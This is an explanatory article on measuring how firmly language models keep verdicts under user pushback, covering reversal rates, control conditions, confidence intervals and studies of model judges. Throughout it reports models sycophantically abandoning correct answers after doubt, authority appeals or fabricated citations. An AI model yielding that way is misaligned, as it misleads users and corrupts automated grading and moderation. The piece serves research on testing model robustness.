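# Measuring how well model judgments withstand persuasion: reversal rates, graded measures and sample sizes

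## What a reversal rate is

A reversal rate is the share of a language model's judgments that change after someone disputes them. Researchers use it to measure how firmly a model such as ChatGPT or Claude keeps to a verdict, such as that an action was wrong, that a post breaks a platform's rules, or that one of two essays is better. The measure comes largely from research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate. Many papers call a reversal a "flip".

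A researcher gives the model an item, which is a question, case or pair of texts that calls for a verdict, and records the answer. The researcher then sends a challenge, a message that disputes the answer or argues for a different one, and asks for the verdict again. If the two verdicts differ, the judgment has reversed.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, describe a case in which a model had to judge whether someone who poured water on an open wound to clean it had done something morally wrong or morally acceptable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose "acceptable" all 21 times it was asked. Huang and Zhang then replayed the conversation with only a request for a final answer, as a control, and the model kept "acceptable". When they replayed it with one added sentence, a challenge in which the user was fairly confident of the opposite opinion but gave no reason, the model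 answered "wrong". They picked this case because it is short and clean, so it doesn't show how common reversals are. Over their full set of 240 such vignettes, the same kind of challenge changed Sonnet 5's verdict 25.5 percentage points more often than the control did.

Models now make so many judgments that the stability of those judgments matters outside the laboratory. Developers have models grade other models, both in benchmarks (standard tests that rank systems) and in training. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes an example from the training of Claude Opus 4.7, in which the model wrote two responses to each of a set of invented relationship problems and a separate instance of Claude graded them. Developers usually check such judges by their accuracy on examples that experts have labelled. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, points out that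 good accuracy doesn't show whether a judge would keep its verdict if asked again or challenged. The paper acknowledges that most such judges run once and probably never meet an objection. For those, it matters more whether the verdict stays the same when the judge is simply asked again. The paper gives a moderation system that hears appeals as an example of a judge that would meet objections.

Content moderation is a current example. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta had started testing moderation tools built on large language models. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that such models have already replaced half of human review requests.

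People also argue with models about their own lives. In a random sample of a million conversations, Anthropic found that about 6% sought personal guidance, which it divided into nine kinds, including ethics. Users pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships, against an average of 15% elsewhere. Claude's replies were sycophantic in 18% of the conversations with pushback and in 9% of those without. But these are different conversations, and people who push back may well bring harder cases. Asking the same item twice holds the case fixed, so a researcher can separate the effect of the pushback from the effect of the case.

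### The definition and its denominator

Write $v_i^{(0)}$ for the model's first verdict on item $i$ and $v_i^{(c)}$ for its verdict after the challenge. With $N$ items, the reversal rate is

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[v_i^{(c)} \neq v_i^{(0)}\right],$$

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they agree. *Jagged Judges* uses this formula, and Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, define their version the same way, as the probability that the verdict after the challenge differs from the first.

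Where the items have known answers, many studies divide by something smaller than $N$. Both *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) and *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) split the items by whether the first answer was right:

$$R_{\text{harm}} = \Pr(\text{second answer wrong} \mid \text{first answer right}),$$

$$R_{\text{ben}} = \Pr(\text{second answer right} \mid \text{first answer wrong}).$$

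A change away from the correct answer is a harmful reversal, and a change towards it is a beneficial one. If an item has more than two possible answers, a model can also switch from one wrong answer to another. That change counts towards $R$ but not towards the harmful or beneficial reversal rate.

The choice can change the result completely. *Jagged Judges* gives an invented example in which a model judges five items, getting three right at first and two wrong. After an appeal to expert authority, the model reverses two verdicts, so $R$ is 40%. Both of those verdicts had been wrong, so the rate is 0 of 3 among the items it first got right and 2 of 2 among the others.

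The gaps are smaller in real data, but still large. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) reports that GPT-4o mini initially gave the correct answer, meaning the one that matched the benchmark's label, to only 47.9% of moral questions. It abandoned 68.2% of those correct answers when a challenge pointed to the wrong answer. As a share of all the questions, the same reversals come to about 33%, so two papers could report 68% and 33% for identical behaviour.

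The denominator also depends on what the challenge argues for. When Dutta and Moharir asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose the better of two responses and then always argued for the one the judge had rejected, 49% of the verdicts reversed. When they chose which response to argue for without regard to the first verdict, 19.4% reversed. Many challenges in the second arrangement supported the judge's first verdict, which gave the judge little reason to reverse it, but those judgments still count in the denominator. Replies without a readable verdict pose a similar but smaller problem. Huang and Zhang exclude them and check that their main results keep the same sign under the worst-case assumption about them.

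### A study of 200 items

Suppose a model gives a first verdict on 200 items, and a researcher makes three copies of each conversation. One copy continues with a neutral follow-up that only asks for the answer again, one with challenge A and one with challenge B. The model reverses its verdict on 16 items (8%) after the neutral follow-up, 60 (30%) after challenge A and 44 (22%) after challenge B. On 32 items, it reverses in both the challenge A copy and the challenge B copy.

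Since every item meets both challenges, the results for A and B fit in a two-by-two table.

| | Reverses under B | Holds under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reverses under A** | 32 | 28 | 60 |
| **Holds under A** | 12 | 128 | 140 |
| **Total** | 44 | 156 | 200 |

The totals at the edges are the two reversal rates, 60 of 200 under A and 44 of 200 under B. If reversals under A were independent of reversals under B, about 13 items would reverse under both ($200 \times 0.30 \times 0.22$). The actual number is 32, so the two challenges largely reverse the same items. The difference between the rates comes entirely from the discordant pairs, which are the 28 items that reverse only under A and the 12 that reverse only under B. That difference is 28 minus 12, or 16 items, which is 8 percentage points.

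### Chance

A model can change its verdict without being challenged. It generates text one piece at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next piece, and the program then draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature 1 the program follows the model's own probabilities, lower values favour the most likely piece more strongly, and at 0 the program always takes the most likely piece. Temperature 0 should in principle give the same verdict every time, but *Jagged Judges* found that identical repeats with this setting changed between 1.1% of verdicts (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 11.7% (Grok 4.1 Reasoning). Any model that does not accept the setting ran at its default temperature instead, which may explain part of the spread. Some of the 16 reversals after the neutral follow-up would be chance changes of this kind. Others may come from repeating the question, since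 a model may treat a second request as a sign that the first answer was bad.

Chance enters a second time through the choice of items. Another 200 items of the same kind would not give exactly 60 reversals under challenge A. The standard error is the typical size of that wobble, and for a proportion $p$ on $n$ separate items it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For challenge A this gives $\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.70 / 200} = 0.032$, or 3.2 percentage points.

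A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. For challenge A it runs from 23.6% to 36.4%. If many researchers ran the same study on fresh items, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The interval is wider when there are fewer items. If 15 of 50 items are reversed, the rate is also 30%, but the interval runs from about 17% to 43%. Intervals in published work can be even wider. Huang and Zhang examined a small group of conversations in which GPT-6 Astra had committed to a verdict it seldom gave. They found that a message of doubt raised the reversal rate by 16.7 percentage points over the control, with an interval from 0.0 to 37.5. They call such a result unresolved, which they distinguish from evidence of no effect.

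The interval covers only random variation in sampling items of one kind, so it doesn't account for an unusual choice of items. *Jagged Judges* deliberately used borderline cases. On one safety dataset, sustained mild doubt reversed 28.0% of verdicts on those cases, compared with 19.6% on an unfiltered sample from the same dataset.

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if there were no real difference. If challenges A and B were equally effective, each of the 40 discordant pairs would be as likely to fall on A's side as on B's, like a coin toss. Forty tosses split 28 to 12, or more unevenly, about 1.7% of the time, so $p$ is about 0.017 by the simplest of several tests for such a table. By convention, researchers count anything under 0.05 as evidence of a difference. The p-value is often mistaken for the probability that A and B are equally effective,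 which can't be calculated from these data alone.

When there are few reversals, even a one-sided result is weak evidence of an effect. In the main part of Huang and Zhang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra reversed 2 of 480 verdicts after a message of doubt and 0 of 480 in the control condition, and they report $p = 0.5$. If two reversals were distributed at random between two groups of equal size, both would fall in the same group about half the time.

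Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Suppose that A's reversal rate really is 8 percentage points higher than B's, with the same overlap as in the table. A new study with 200 fresh items would then reach $p < 0.05$ in roughly 70% of attempts, and a study with 100 items in roughly 40%. A nonsignificant result from the smaller study would therefore be very weak evidence that the two rates are equal.

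### Three questions, one number

Readers tend to use a reversal rate to judge whether a challenge has any effect, which challenge or model shows a larger effect, and whether the change is for the worse. The 30% for challenge A is not enough by itself to answer any of these questions.

To tell whether the challenge has any effect, we compare the reversal rate with the rate in a control condition that has no challenge. In the made-up study, 8% of the verdicts reverse in the control condition and 30% of A's reverse after a challenge, so A's excess reversal rate is 22 percentage points.

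Comparing A with B is fairly safe because both challenges were tested on the same model and items, but comparing two models is harder. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) treats a verdict as changing only when the push of the suggestion is at least as large as the lead that the model's first answer had over the suggested one. A model with a low reversal rate may therefore be hard to push, or it may have started with larger leads. To address this, the paper sorts the items into five equal groups by the size of the lead and compares suggestions within each group.

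The ranking can also change with the type of challenge. Across ten models, Huang and Zhang found almost no agreement (an average rank correlation of −0.01) between the ranking under messages that state the opposite opinion and the ranking under messages that only dispute the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was firmer than GPT-5 mini when the message stated the opposite opinion (it moved 13.1 points, compared with 38.1) but less firm when the message only disputed the answer (21.7 points, compared with 4.7).

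Judging whether a change is for the worse requires a correct answer to compare it with. On factual questions, Kim and Flanigan found that GPT-4o gave up 6.4% of its right answers under misleading challenges and corrected 20.9% of its wrong ones under helpful challenges, which is roughly the desired pattern. On moral questions the figures were 13.1% and 15.3%, so the direction of the challenge made little difference. The moral comparison depends on the accuracy of its labels, which there is some reason to doubt. Before any challenge, the nine models in the study matched the moral labels on two-option questions an average of 50.3% of the time. Huang and Zhang, who draw their vignettes from the same collection, decline to treat its labels as the truth.

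Some judgments have no labels. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) studies models as aids to legal decisions and concentrates on hard questions with no agreed answer. A judge should sometimes yield to a compelling argument, but not to every argument. On such questions, a researcher can still count reversals and compare them across arguments, but has no answer key for sorting them into harmful and beneficial ones.

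## Before-and-after studies without a control

The early studies counted reversals after a challenge but had no control condition. Papers published in 2026 still quote the reversal rates from those studies.

### The early studies

In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran their FlipFlop experiment on ten models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The items came from seven classification tasks, such as spotting a logical fallacy, answering a science question or deciding what a consumer contract allows. Two tasks supplied 400 items each and the other five 100 each. The researchers excluded any model-task pair whose first answers were less than five points better than guessing.

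The researchers used five challenges, none of which named another answer. Two only asked whether the model was certain, one also expressed disagreement, and two appealed to authority (one to a teacher, the other to the user's own doctorate). Models often rambled, so only 82% of these replies contained a readable verdict. When a reply didn't contain one, the researchers asked once more for a final answer, which brought the share of usable conversations to 97%.

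On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The 46% is a share of all completed conversations, whether the first answer was right or wrong. The plain average of the ten model rates in the paper is about 44%, so the 46% is probably a weighted average. The rates ranged from 10.3% for Google's PaLM 2 Bison to 69.4% for the smaller of two Llama 2 models. The wording of the follow-up message mattered about as much as the model. Models changed 23.5% and 27.3% of their answers after the two questions about certainty, 47.0% and 54.4% after the two appeals to authority, and 57.3% after the message that expressed disagreement.

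Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, challenged each answer once by disagreeing and asking whether the model was sure. After the model replied, they asked for its final answer. They tested Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B on six sets of questions from five collections, one of which they used in two formats. GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of all questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. Claude 1.3's accuracy also fell the most, by an average of 27% over the six sets.

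Sharma and colleagues also counted how often models admitted error, which ranged from 42% of questions for GPT-4 to 98% for Claude 1.3. But admissions are a poor measure of how often models change their answers. In the FlipFlop conversations, Claude 2 apologised 13.5% of the time and changed 56.5% of its answers, while Cohere's Command-XL apologised 43.0% of the time and changed 14.7%.

Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025), in *SycEval*, extended the design to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 500 mathematics questions and 500 medical ones. They used four strengths of challenge, each adding to the one before: a plain contradiction, a claim of expertise, a justification and a fabricated citation. Each strength had an in-context version, which followed the model's answer, and a preemptive version, which opened a new conversation and came before the question. On the mathematics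 questions, 61.75% of answers changed with the preemptive version and 56.52% with the in-context one. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, trace this gap partly to the wording, because at the two weaker strengths only the preemptive version names an answer.

Three models each faced eight challenges on 1,000 questions, which makes 24,000 responses. The headline rate of 58.19% covers only the 15,345 responses left after the researchers removed those classed as erroneous, a label for refusals and off-topic replies. The 8,655 removed responses are 36% of the total. The rate over all the responses would be 37% if none of the removed ones included a change of answer, and 73% if all of them did.

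### What a raw rate mixes together

A raw reversal rate counts every change of answer, whatever caused it. Even when the challenge caused the change, the model may have been responding to the argument or just to the fact that a user disagreed.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the effect of a counterargument's reasoning from the effect of hearing it from a user by presenting the same counterargument in two ways. They sampled 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice datasets and took the counterarguments from other models that had reached a different answer. In one condition, a user gave the model the rival answer as a reply. In the other, the model saw its own answer and the rival one side by side and chose the more accurate. The models endorsed the rival answer more often when it came from a user in reply, so the reversal rate under a reasoned challenge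 is a weaker measure of the reasoning's strength than it appears.

Other changes correct real errors. Fanous and colleagues call a change from a wrong answer to a right one "progressive" sycophancy and include it in the 58.19%. Of the 8,929 changes in that figure, 6,679 went from wrong to right (43.5% of scored responses) and 2,250 went from right to wrong (14.7%). The result was a net gain in right answers of about 29 percentage points, even though most responses counted as sycophantic.

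This direction follows partly from the design. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which reuses the protocol, explains that the challenge uses the true answer if the model's first answer was wrong and an invented wrong answer if it was right. A model that accepted every challenge would therefore correct all its errors and abandon all its right answers. Fanous and colleagues also found the most corrections under plain contradiction and the most changes from right to wrong under a fabricated citation. *FIGS* (2026) objects that the overall rate gives the same label to yielding to pressure without new evidence and accepting a valid correction.

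The overall rate also depends on how many first answers were wrong. Kim and Khashabi chose their items so that roughly half of each model's first answers were right, although GPT-4.1 nano got only 40% right. Without this balancing, a weak model has more errors to correct than a strong one, and its overall rate may be higher for that reason alone.

A challenge can also lead to a correction by giving the model a chance to reason in writing. For AQuA, a set of questions that need several steps of reasoning, Sharma and colleagues first asked for only the answer choice. The model could then reason in its reply to the challenge before giving a final answer. AQuA was the only set on which accuracy did not tend to fall significantly, and they note that written reasoning can raise accuracy on tasks of this kind. A neutral request to explain the answer might have led to the same corrections.

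Models may also favour one label when asked to reconsider. On FlipFlop's logical fallacy task, 94% of Claude 1.3's changes went from "invalid" to "valid", while 77% of GPT-4's went the other way. The challenges named no answer, so their content can't explain the direction. The first answers might explain it, because a model that answers "invalid" nearly every time has few chances to change from "valid".

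Random variation can also cause reversals. Laban and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to limit it. Sharma and colleagues did the same for multiple-choice questions but used temperature 1 for free text, and Fanous and colleagues kept the models' default settings. Chance therefore probably contributes different amounts to the three headline rates. Gupta and colleagues point out that temperature 0 can also hide reversals. If a model changes its answer in 20% of draws, its most likely reply is still to keep it, so a study that records only the most likely reply finds no reversals.

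### Returning to the usual answer

A model's first answer can also be unusual for that model. Suppose a model gives verdict X in 80% of draws on every item and the opposite verdict in the other 20%. It judges 1,000 items, then judges them again with no memory of its first answers and no challenge. It first gives X on 800 items and changes 160 of those verdicts (20%) the second time. It first gives the opposite verdict on the other 200 items and changes 160 of those (80%). The overall reversal rate is 32%, even though there was no attempt to persuade the model.

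In general, if the model gives X with probability $p$ and draws its second answer afresh, then

$$\Pr(\text{reversal} \mid X \text{ first}) = 1-p, \qquad \Pr(\text{reversal} \mid \text{other first}) = p,$$

and the overall rate is $2p(1-p)$.

| Share of draws giving X | X answers reversed | Other answers reversed | All answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 2.0% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% | 9.5% |
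| 80% | 20% | 80% | 32.0% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 48.0% |

If X happens to be the correct answer, the model in the 80% row abandons a fifth of its right answers and fixes four fifths of its wrong ones, which looks like good judgment. All ten FlipFlop models showed a milder form of this pattern. GPT-4, for instance, changed 10.4% of its right answers and 30.3% of its wrong ones. Laban and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that models are less certain when they are wrong, but a model can produce the same pattern without recognising any of its errors.

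The calculation applies more to some studies than to others, depending on how they obtain their first answers. At temperature 0, as in FlipFlop, the first answer is usually the model's most common one, so fresh draws can explain little of the reversal rate. Fresh draws could explain more of the reversals in SycEval, especially in its preemptive half, where the model answers in a new conversation that doesn't contain its first answer.

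Selecting items by their first answer reintroduces the problem in another form. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a medical study with 1.2 million trials, challenges models with false claims and, in its multi-turn trials, keeps only conversations in which the first answer was correct. If a model got a question right in 30% of draws, those correct answers would enter the count, and fresh draws would reverse 70% of them even without a challenge.

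A model's second answer isn't independent of its first, because the first stays in the conversation and makes the model more likely to repeat it. To measure this effect, Huang and Zhang took moral vignettes on which a model's repeated answers had been split, placed the model's less common verdict in the conversation, and asked again without any challenge. Independent answers would have reversed 79% of these verdicts, whereas the nine models, pooled, reversed about 33%. The formula therefore overstates this source of reversals by a factor of more than two, but a third of the verdicts still changed without any argument against them. Even after a user message endorsed their less common verdicts, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna abandoned about 39% of them.

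*It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier work that treats the first response as the model's assessment and any later change as sycophancy. That assumption is wrong if the first response was one the model rarely gives. Sharma and colleagues partly checked for this by asking the models how confident they were. Accuracy still fell among answers with a stated confidence above 95%, which makes it less likely that wavering explains their result. But a model's stated confidence may not match how often it would repeat the answer, which they didn't measure.

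### What the design can establish

Without a control, a low raw rate is more informative than a high one. PaLM 2 Bison changed 10.3% of its answers, so the challenges can't have overturned many more than that unless they also prevented changes that would otherwise have happened. The smaller Llama 2 changed 69.4%, but a neutral follow-up might also have produced many of those changes.

A study without a control can still compare different challenges on the same items. One FlipFlop challenge asked only whether the model was certain, and another added a short expression of disagreement before the same question. The reversal rate was 30 percentage points higher with the second challenge. Chance and re-asking should affect both rates about equally, so most of the difference probably comes from the disagreement.

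A fall in accuracy is also better evidence than the reversal rate. In the 80% example, 160 verdicts moved in each direction and the share of X didn't change. Fresh draws change many answers but not average accuracy, so they can't explain the 17-point fall in FlipFlop or the falls that Sharma and colleagues found, though re-asking still could. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a net measure gives a perfect score to a model that never changes an answer, however many mistakes it keeps, because its accuracy doesn't fall.

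The design can't show what share of verdicts a challenge overturned. It also can't rank models by how persuadable they are, since they differ in how often their answers change without a challenge and in how many errors they have to correct. The old rates don't carry over to current models either. Huang and Zhang tested ten models in 2026 and found that merely asking whether they were certain raised the reversal rate over the control by less than 3 percentage points on average. In FlipFlop, 27.3% of answers were reversed after the same kind of question. The gap between the two figures doesn't measure progress, because Huang and Zhang subtracted a control and used moral vignettes, most of which the models answer decisively, though newer models may well be harder to sway.

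## Studies that compare a challenge with a control

Later studies add the control condition that the early ones lacked, but they use different kinds of control. Subtracting each kind removes different causes of reversal, so the result depends on which control a study uses.

### Four kinds of control

The simplest control is exact repetition, which means asking the model the same question in a new conversation and counting how often the verdict differs. This measures the randomness in how a model generates text. But a challenged model also sees its own first answer and has to answer a second time, and exact repetition reproduces neither condition. The resulting baseline may be too high, because seeing its first answer tends to make a model keep its verdict, or too low, because a second request can itself prompt a change.

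A neutral follow-up deals with both problems by leaving the first answer in the conversation and asking for the verdict again without disputing it. But its neutrality depends on wording, since a request to reconsider may suggest a mistake and a request to confirm that the answer was fine.

The third control deletes the challenge and keeps every other character of the conversation. Huang and Zhang used it in an experiment where the user's second message has a challenge, a fixed linking sentence and a request for a final answer in a set form. Nothing replaces the deleted words, so there is no neutral message whose tone might affect the answer. Huang and Zhang compared their design with 14 earlier studies and found this control in none of them, though seven had a partial version, such as a neutralised message or a single question with the user's opinion removed. They chose the headings of that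 comparison to match their own design, so the comparison favours it.

A control made by deleting part of the challenge still differs from it in length. Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of length by adding an irrelevant sentence to a challenge. Llama 3.1 8B then gave up 70.0% of its right answers instead of 59.5%, while the rates for two small Qwen models rose by about a percentage point or less. The Llama result comes from only 38 items, so it may be partly due to chance.

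The fourth control concerns the direction of a change. The researcher chooses the challenge's target, which is the answer it will argue for, without looking at the model's first verdict, usually so that each answer is the target about half the time. If the challenge always argues against the first verdict, every reversal on a two-option item is also a move towards the target, so the researcher can't tell whether the model followed the argument or would have abandoned its verdict after any sign of disagreement. With independent targets, a model that follows arguments will end up at the target more often than it does after a neutral follow-up, while a model that changes its verdict regardless of what the challenge argues for won't.

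### Excess and scaled reversal rates

Write $R_c$ for the reversal rate under a challenge and $R_0$ for the rate in the control condition. The excess reversal rate is

$$E = R_c - R_0.$$

For challenge A in the 200-item example, $E$ was a net 22 percentage points, or 44 items. If some of the 16 verdicts that changed after the neutral follow-up did not change under challenge A, more than 44 verdicts changed only under the challenge.

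A challenge can't add a reversal where one would have happened anyway. Only 92% of the verdicts held in the control condition, so some researchers may prefer to express the excess as a share of those:

$$S = \frac{R_c - R_0}{1 - R_0} = \frac{0.22}{0.92} \approx 24\%.$$

The scaled rate $S$ is the lowest share of otherwise stable verdicts that the challenge could have overturned, given the totals. It equals the actual share only if every verdict that changed in the control condition would also have changed under the challenge. In that case, challenge A overturned 44 of the 184 stable verdicts, or 24%. If none of the 16 verdicts that changed in the control condition changed under challenge A, the challenge overturned 60 of the 184, or 33%. A researcher who ran both conditions on the same items can count the overlap instead of assuming it, although with one answer per condition the count still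 includes some chance changes.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, popularised a closely related measure in economics. Their persuasion rate estimates the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who receive it and would not have behaved that way already:

$$f = \frac{y_T - y_C}{e_T - e_C} \cdot \frac{1}{1 - y_0}.$$

Here $y_T$ and $y_C$ are the shares of the treatment and control groups who show the behaviour, $e_T$ and $e_C$ are the shares who receive the message, and $y_0$ is the share who would show the behaviour with no message. In a model experiment, every challenged conversation contains the challenge and no control conversation does, so $e_T - e_C = 1$, $y_0$ is the control rate, and the formula reduces to $S$. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a voter who already supports a candidate can't be persuaded to do so, whereas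 a verdict that changed in the control condition may have changed by chance and might not change if the trial were repeated.

Scaling matters most when control rates differ. An excess of 22 points is 24% of the available room if the control rate is 8%, but 37% if it is 40%. Control rates for real models can differ nearly that much. Huang and Zhang also used an arithmetic task in which a model tracks two counters through many rounds of a simple program and says whether one ends above a threshold. In the control condition, Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed up to 26% of its verdicts on long programs, while three other models (Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) reversed about 1% or fewer on the longest programs they faced. Anyone using the raw reversal rate would count all of Haiku's instability as persuasion.

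Subtracting the control rate can also mislead. In one arithmetic experiment, Huang and Zhang replaced Sonnet 4.6's first answer with either a bare verdict or a verdict plus the number behind it. In the control condition, the model reversed 13.3% of the bare verdicts and 2.4% of those with a number. When a user stated a fairly confident contrary opinion, the reversal rate was only 5.7 points higher for verdicts with a number. The excess rate was 16 to 17 points higher, mostly because those verdicts had a lower control rate. Someone who saw only the excess rates would conclude that stating the number made the model much easier to persuade. A study should therefore report $R_c$ and $R_0$ alongside their difference.

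### Choosing what the challenge argues for

Dutta and Moharir used repetition, a neutral follow-up and independent targets in one study. They took 100 prompts, each with two candidate responses, from MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two benchmarks of how well models follow instructions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each judged which response in every pair was better, at temperature 0, which gave 200 first verdicts. The challenges expressed doubt, appealed to expert authority or offered evidence for one response.

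Exact repetition changed 2 of the 200 verdicts (1%), and the neutral follow-up changed none. Challenges that always opposed the first verdict had an average reversal rate of 49% across the three types, and the appeal to authority alone reached 74%. The choice of control hardly matters here, since the average is 48 points above the rate for exact repetition and 49 above the rate for the neutral follow-up. This is strong evidence that the challenges caused the reversals in these two judges.

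With independent targets, where the average was 19.4%, the appeal to authority again had the largest effect (31.7%). Dutta and Moharir also measured whether the judges moved towards the target $t$:

$$DS = \Pr(v^{(c)} = t) - \Pr(v^{(n)} = t),$$

where $v^{(n)}$ is the verdict after the neutral follow-up. The judges chose the target response 51.3% of the time after the neutral follow-up and 49.4% after a challenge. The published difference is −1.8 points, so the challenges produced no net movement towards the responses they argued for.

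The steering figure, $DS$, was just below zero, which means that judgments moved away from the target slightly more often than towards it. Assuming that the neutral follow-up changed nothing in this run either, about 9% of all judgments moved to the target and 11% moved away from it. The judge therefore reversed roughly 18% of its verdicts after an opposing challenge and roughly 21% after a supporting one. These rates don't fit the obvious explanation for the fall in reversals from 49% to 19.4%, which is that about half of the challenges now supported the judge's first verdict. If only opposing challenges had caused reversals, every reversal would have been a move towards the target, and $DS$ would have been about +19 points.

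It is odd for a judge to abandon a verdict after hearing an argument for it. The doubt and authority messages may have signalled disagreement whichever response they named, and the judges may have reacted to that. But this would not explain why opposing challenges reversed 49% of verdicts in the main run and only about 18% here. Some other difference between the runs, perhaps in the wording, probably explains much of that gap, so the 19.4% is not simply a diluted version of the 49%.

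Dutta and Moharir also gave 59 judgments a sequence of three challenges, with independently chosen targets. The verdict differed from the original in 6 judgments (10.2%) after the doubt message, 23 (39.0%) after the appeal to authority and 11 (18.6%) after the evidence, so at least 12 had returned to their original verdict by the end. Of the 59, 27 reversed at least once, and a study that recorded only the final verdict would have missed most of them. The order was fixed, so the peak after the appeal to authority might reflect the appeal itself, its position as the second challenge, or both. A matching sequence of three neutral follow-ups would show how much of the movement comes from repeated asking.

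### A score that counts one event twice

To summarise robustness in one number, Dutta and Moharir propose the Evaluation Robustness Score:

$$\text{ERS} = 1 - (\alpha \, PS + \beta \, DS), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1.$$

$PS$ is the reversal rate under challenge, and $DS$ is the steering figure with negative values set to zero. The two parts have equal weight.

The score behaves strangely when the challenge always opposes the first verdict. With two options, choosing the target and reversing the verdict are then the same event, so $\Pr(v^{(c)} = t) = PS$. The neutral follow-up reversed nothing, so $\Pr(v^{(n)} = t) = 0$. It follows that $DS = PS$, and

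$$\text{ERS} = 1 - (\alpha + \beta)\,PS = 1 - PS = 1 - 0.49 = 0.51.$$

This matches the published score of about 0.51. The weights cancel, so changing them would not affect the score, which adds no information beyond the 49%. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that reversal and movement towards the target coincide in this arrangement, which is why they added the run with independent targets.

In that run, $DS$ is zero after the adjustment for negative values, and the score is $1 - 0.5 \times 0.194 = 0.903$. Comparing 0.51 with 0.903 exaggerates the improvement, because the formula now counts each reversal at half weight. Without the steering term, the scores would be 0.51 and 0.81. With balanced targets, a judge that reversed every verdict, whatever the challenge argued for, would score 0.50, almost the same as a judge that reversed half its verdicts under opposing challenges. It is more useful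 to report the two components separately.

### Different challenges, different rankings

A good control isolates the effect of one challenge, but another challenge may give a different result. Huang and Zhang tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in about 760,000 replayed conversations, most of them on 240 moral vignettes. For each vignette, they first collected 21 answers from the model and then replayed a typical one, followed by a challenge or by the control. For each item, they calculated the share of replays in which the verdict changed, subtracted the same share in the control condition, and averaged the differences:

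$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat r_{i,\text{challenge}} - \hat r_{i,\text{control}}\right).$$

This is the excess reversal rate with several replays per item. Three of the challenges asserted the opposite verdict with different levels of confidence, and three disputed the answer without offering another. The other three messages were two insults and a message of support.

Noise in the rankings doesn't explain the near-zero agreement between the two main types of challenge, because the rankings were consistent within each type. The ten models in the ranking analysis came out in similar orders under all three asserted opinions, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and under all three disputes, with 0.88. The 95% interval for agreement between the two types was −0.06 to 0.21. With reworded challenges on 80 new vignettes, the gap between agreement within a type and agreement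 across types was smaller but still clear, at 0.65 compared with 0.86 in the main data. The gap also depends partly on the answer format, since it shrank when the models had to answer yes or no.

A ranking of models by reversal rate is therefore specific to the type of message used, at least on moral vignettes with free-form answers.

Stating the user's opinion more confidently didn't reliably produce more reversals. As the opinion went from hesitant to fairly confident to certain, the excess rate rose for Sonnet 5 (18.5, 25.8 and 31.2 points) and fell for Haiku 4.5 (35.6, 14.4 and 10.8). For GPT-5 mini it peaked in the middle, at 39.8. Small changes in wording could have as large an effect. Replacing one mild dispute with an earlier version of the same message shifted Sonnet 5's result by 20.2 points, although rewording the fairly confident opinion moved eight of the ten models by at most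 one point. Using a control that omits the challenge doesn't remove this problem, because the difference between the challenge and the control still measures the effect of one particular sentence.

### Boundary items

The choice of items matters at least as much as the choice of challenge. From the 21 first answers, Huang and Zhang calculated how close each item lay to the model's own boundary:

$$u = 1 - |2\hat p - 1|,$$

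where $\hat p$ is the share of answers giving one of the two verdicts. If all 21 agree, $u$ is 0, and an even split would make it 1. They treated items with $u$ of at least 0.35 as near the boundary, which means that at least 4 of the 21 answers went the other way.

The fairly confident opinion raised the reversal rate by 39.7 points more on these boundary items than on items where all 21 answers agreed. The gap was 36.5 points for the mild dispute. Sonnet 5 was the most extreme case. The opinion changed its verdict 91.7 points more often than the control did on its ten boundary items, and 17.5 points more often on the unanimous ones. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, as its verdicts didn't move at any distance from the boundary.

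An average over all items hides this difference, because most vignettes were easy for the models. Imagine a model with an excess rate of 10 points on 200 unanimous items and 50 points on 40 boundary items. Its average is

$$\frac{200 \times 10 + 40 \times 50}{240} \approx 17 \text{ points}.$$

With 120 items of each kind, the average would be 30 points, even though the model behaves the same way on each kind. Just including harder cases would have made the model look much less firm.

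Unanimous items still matter. In the made-up example they supply half of the total effect, and Huang and Zhang found about the same share for the three models that stated opinions moved most. An answer that a model gives 21 times out of 21 can still yield to one sentence. (Twenty-one matching answers don't prove certainty, since the model might still give the other verdict in as many as 13% of draws.)

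Models are also hard to compare because an item near the boundary for one is often easy for another, so two models face different numbers of hard cases on the same vignettes. The remedy is to report the excess rate separately for boundary and unanimous items, along with the number of each.

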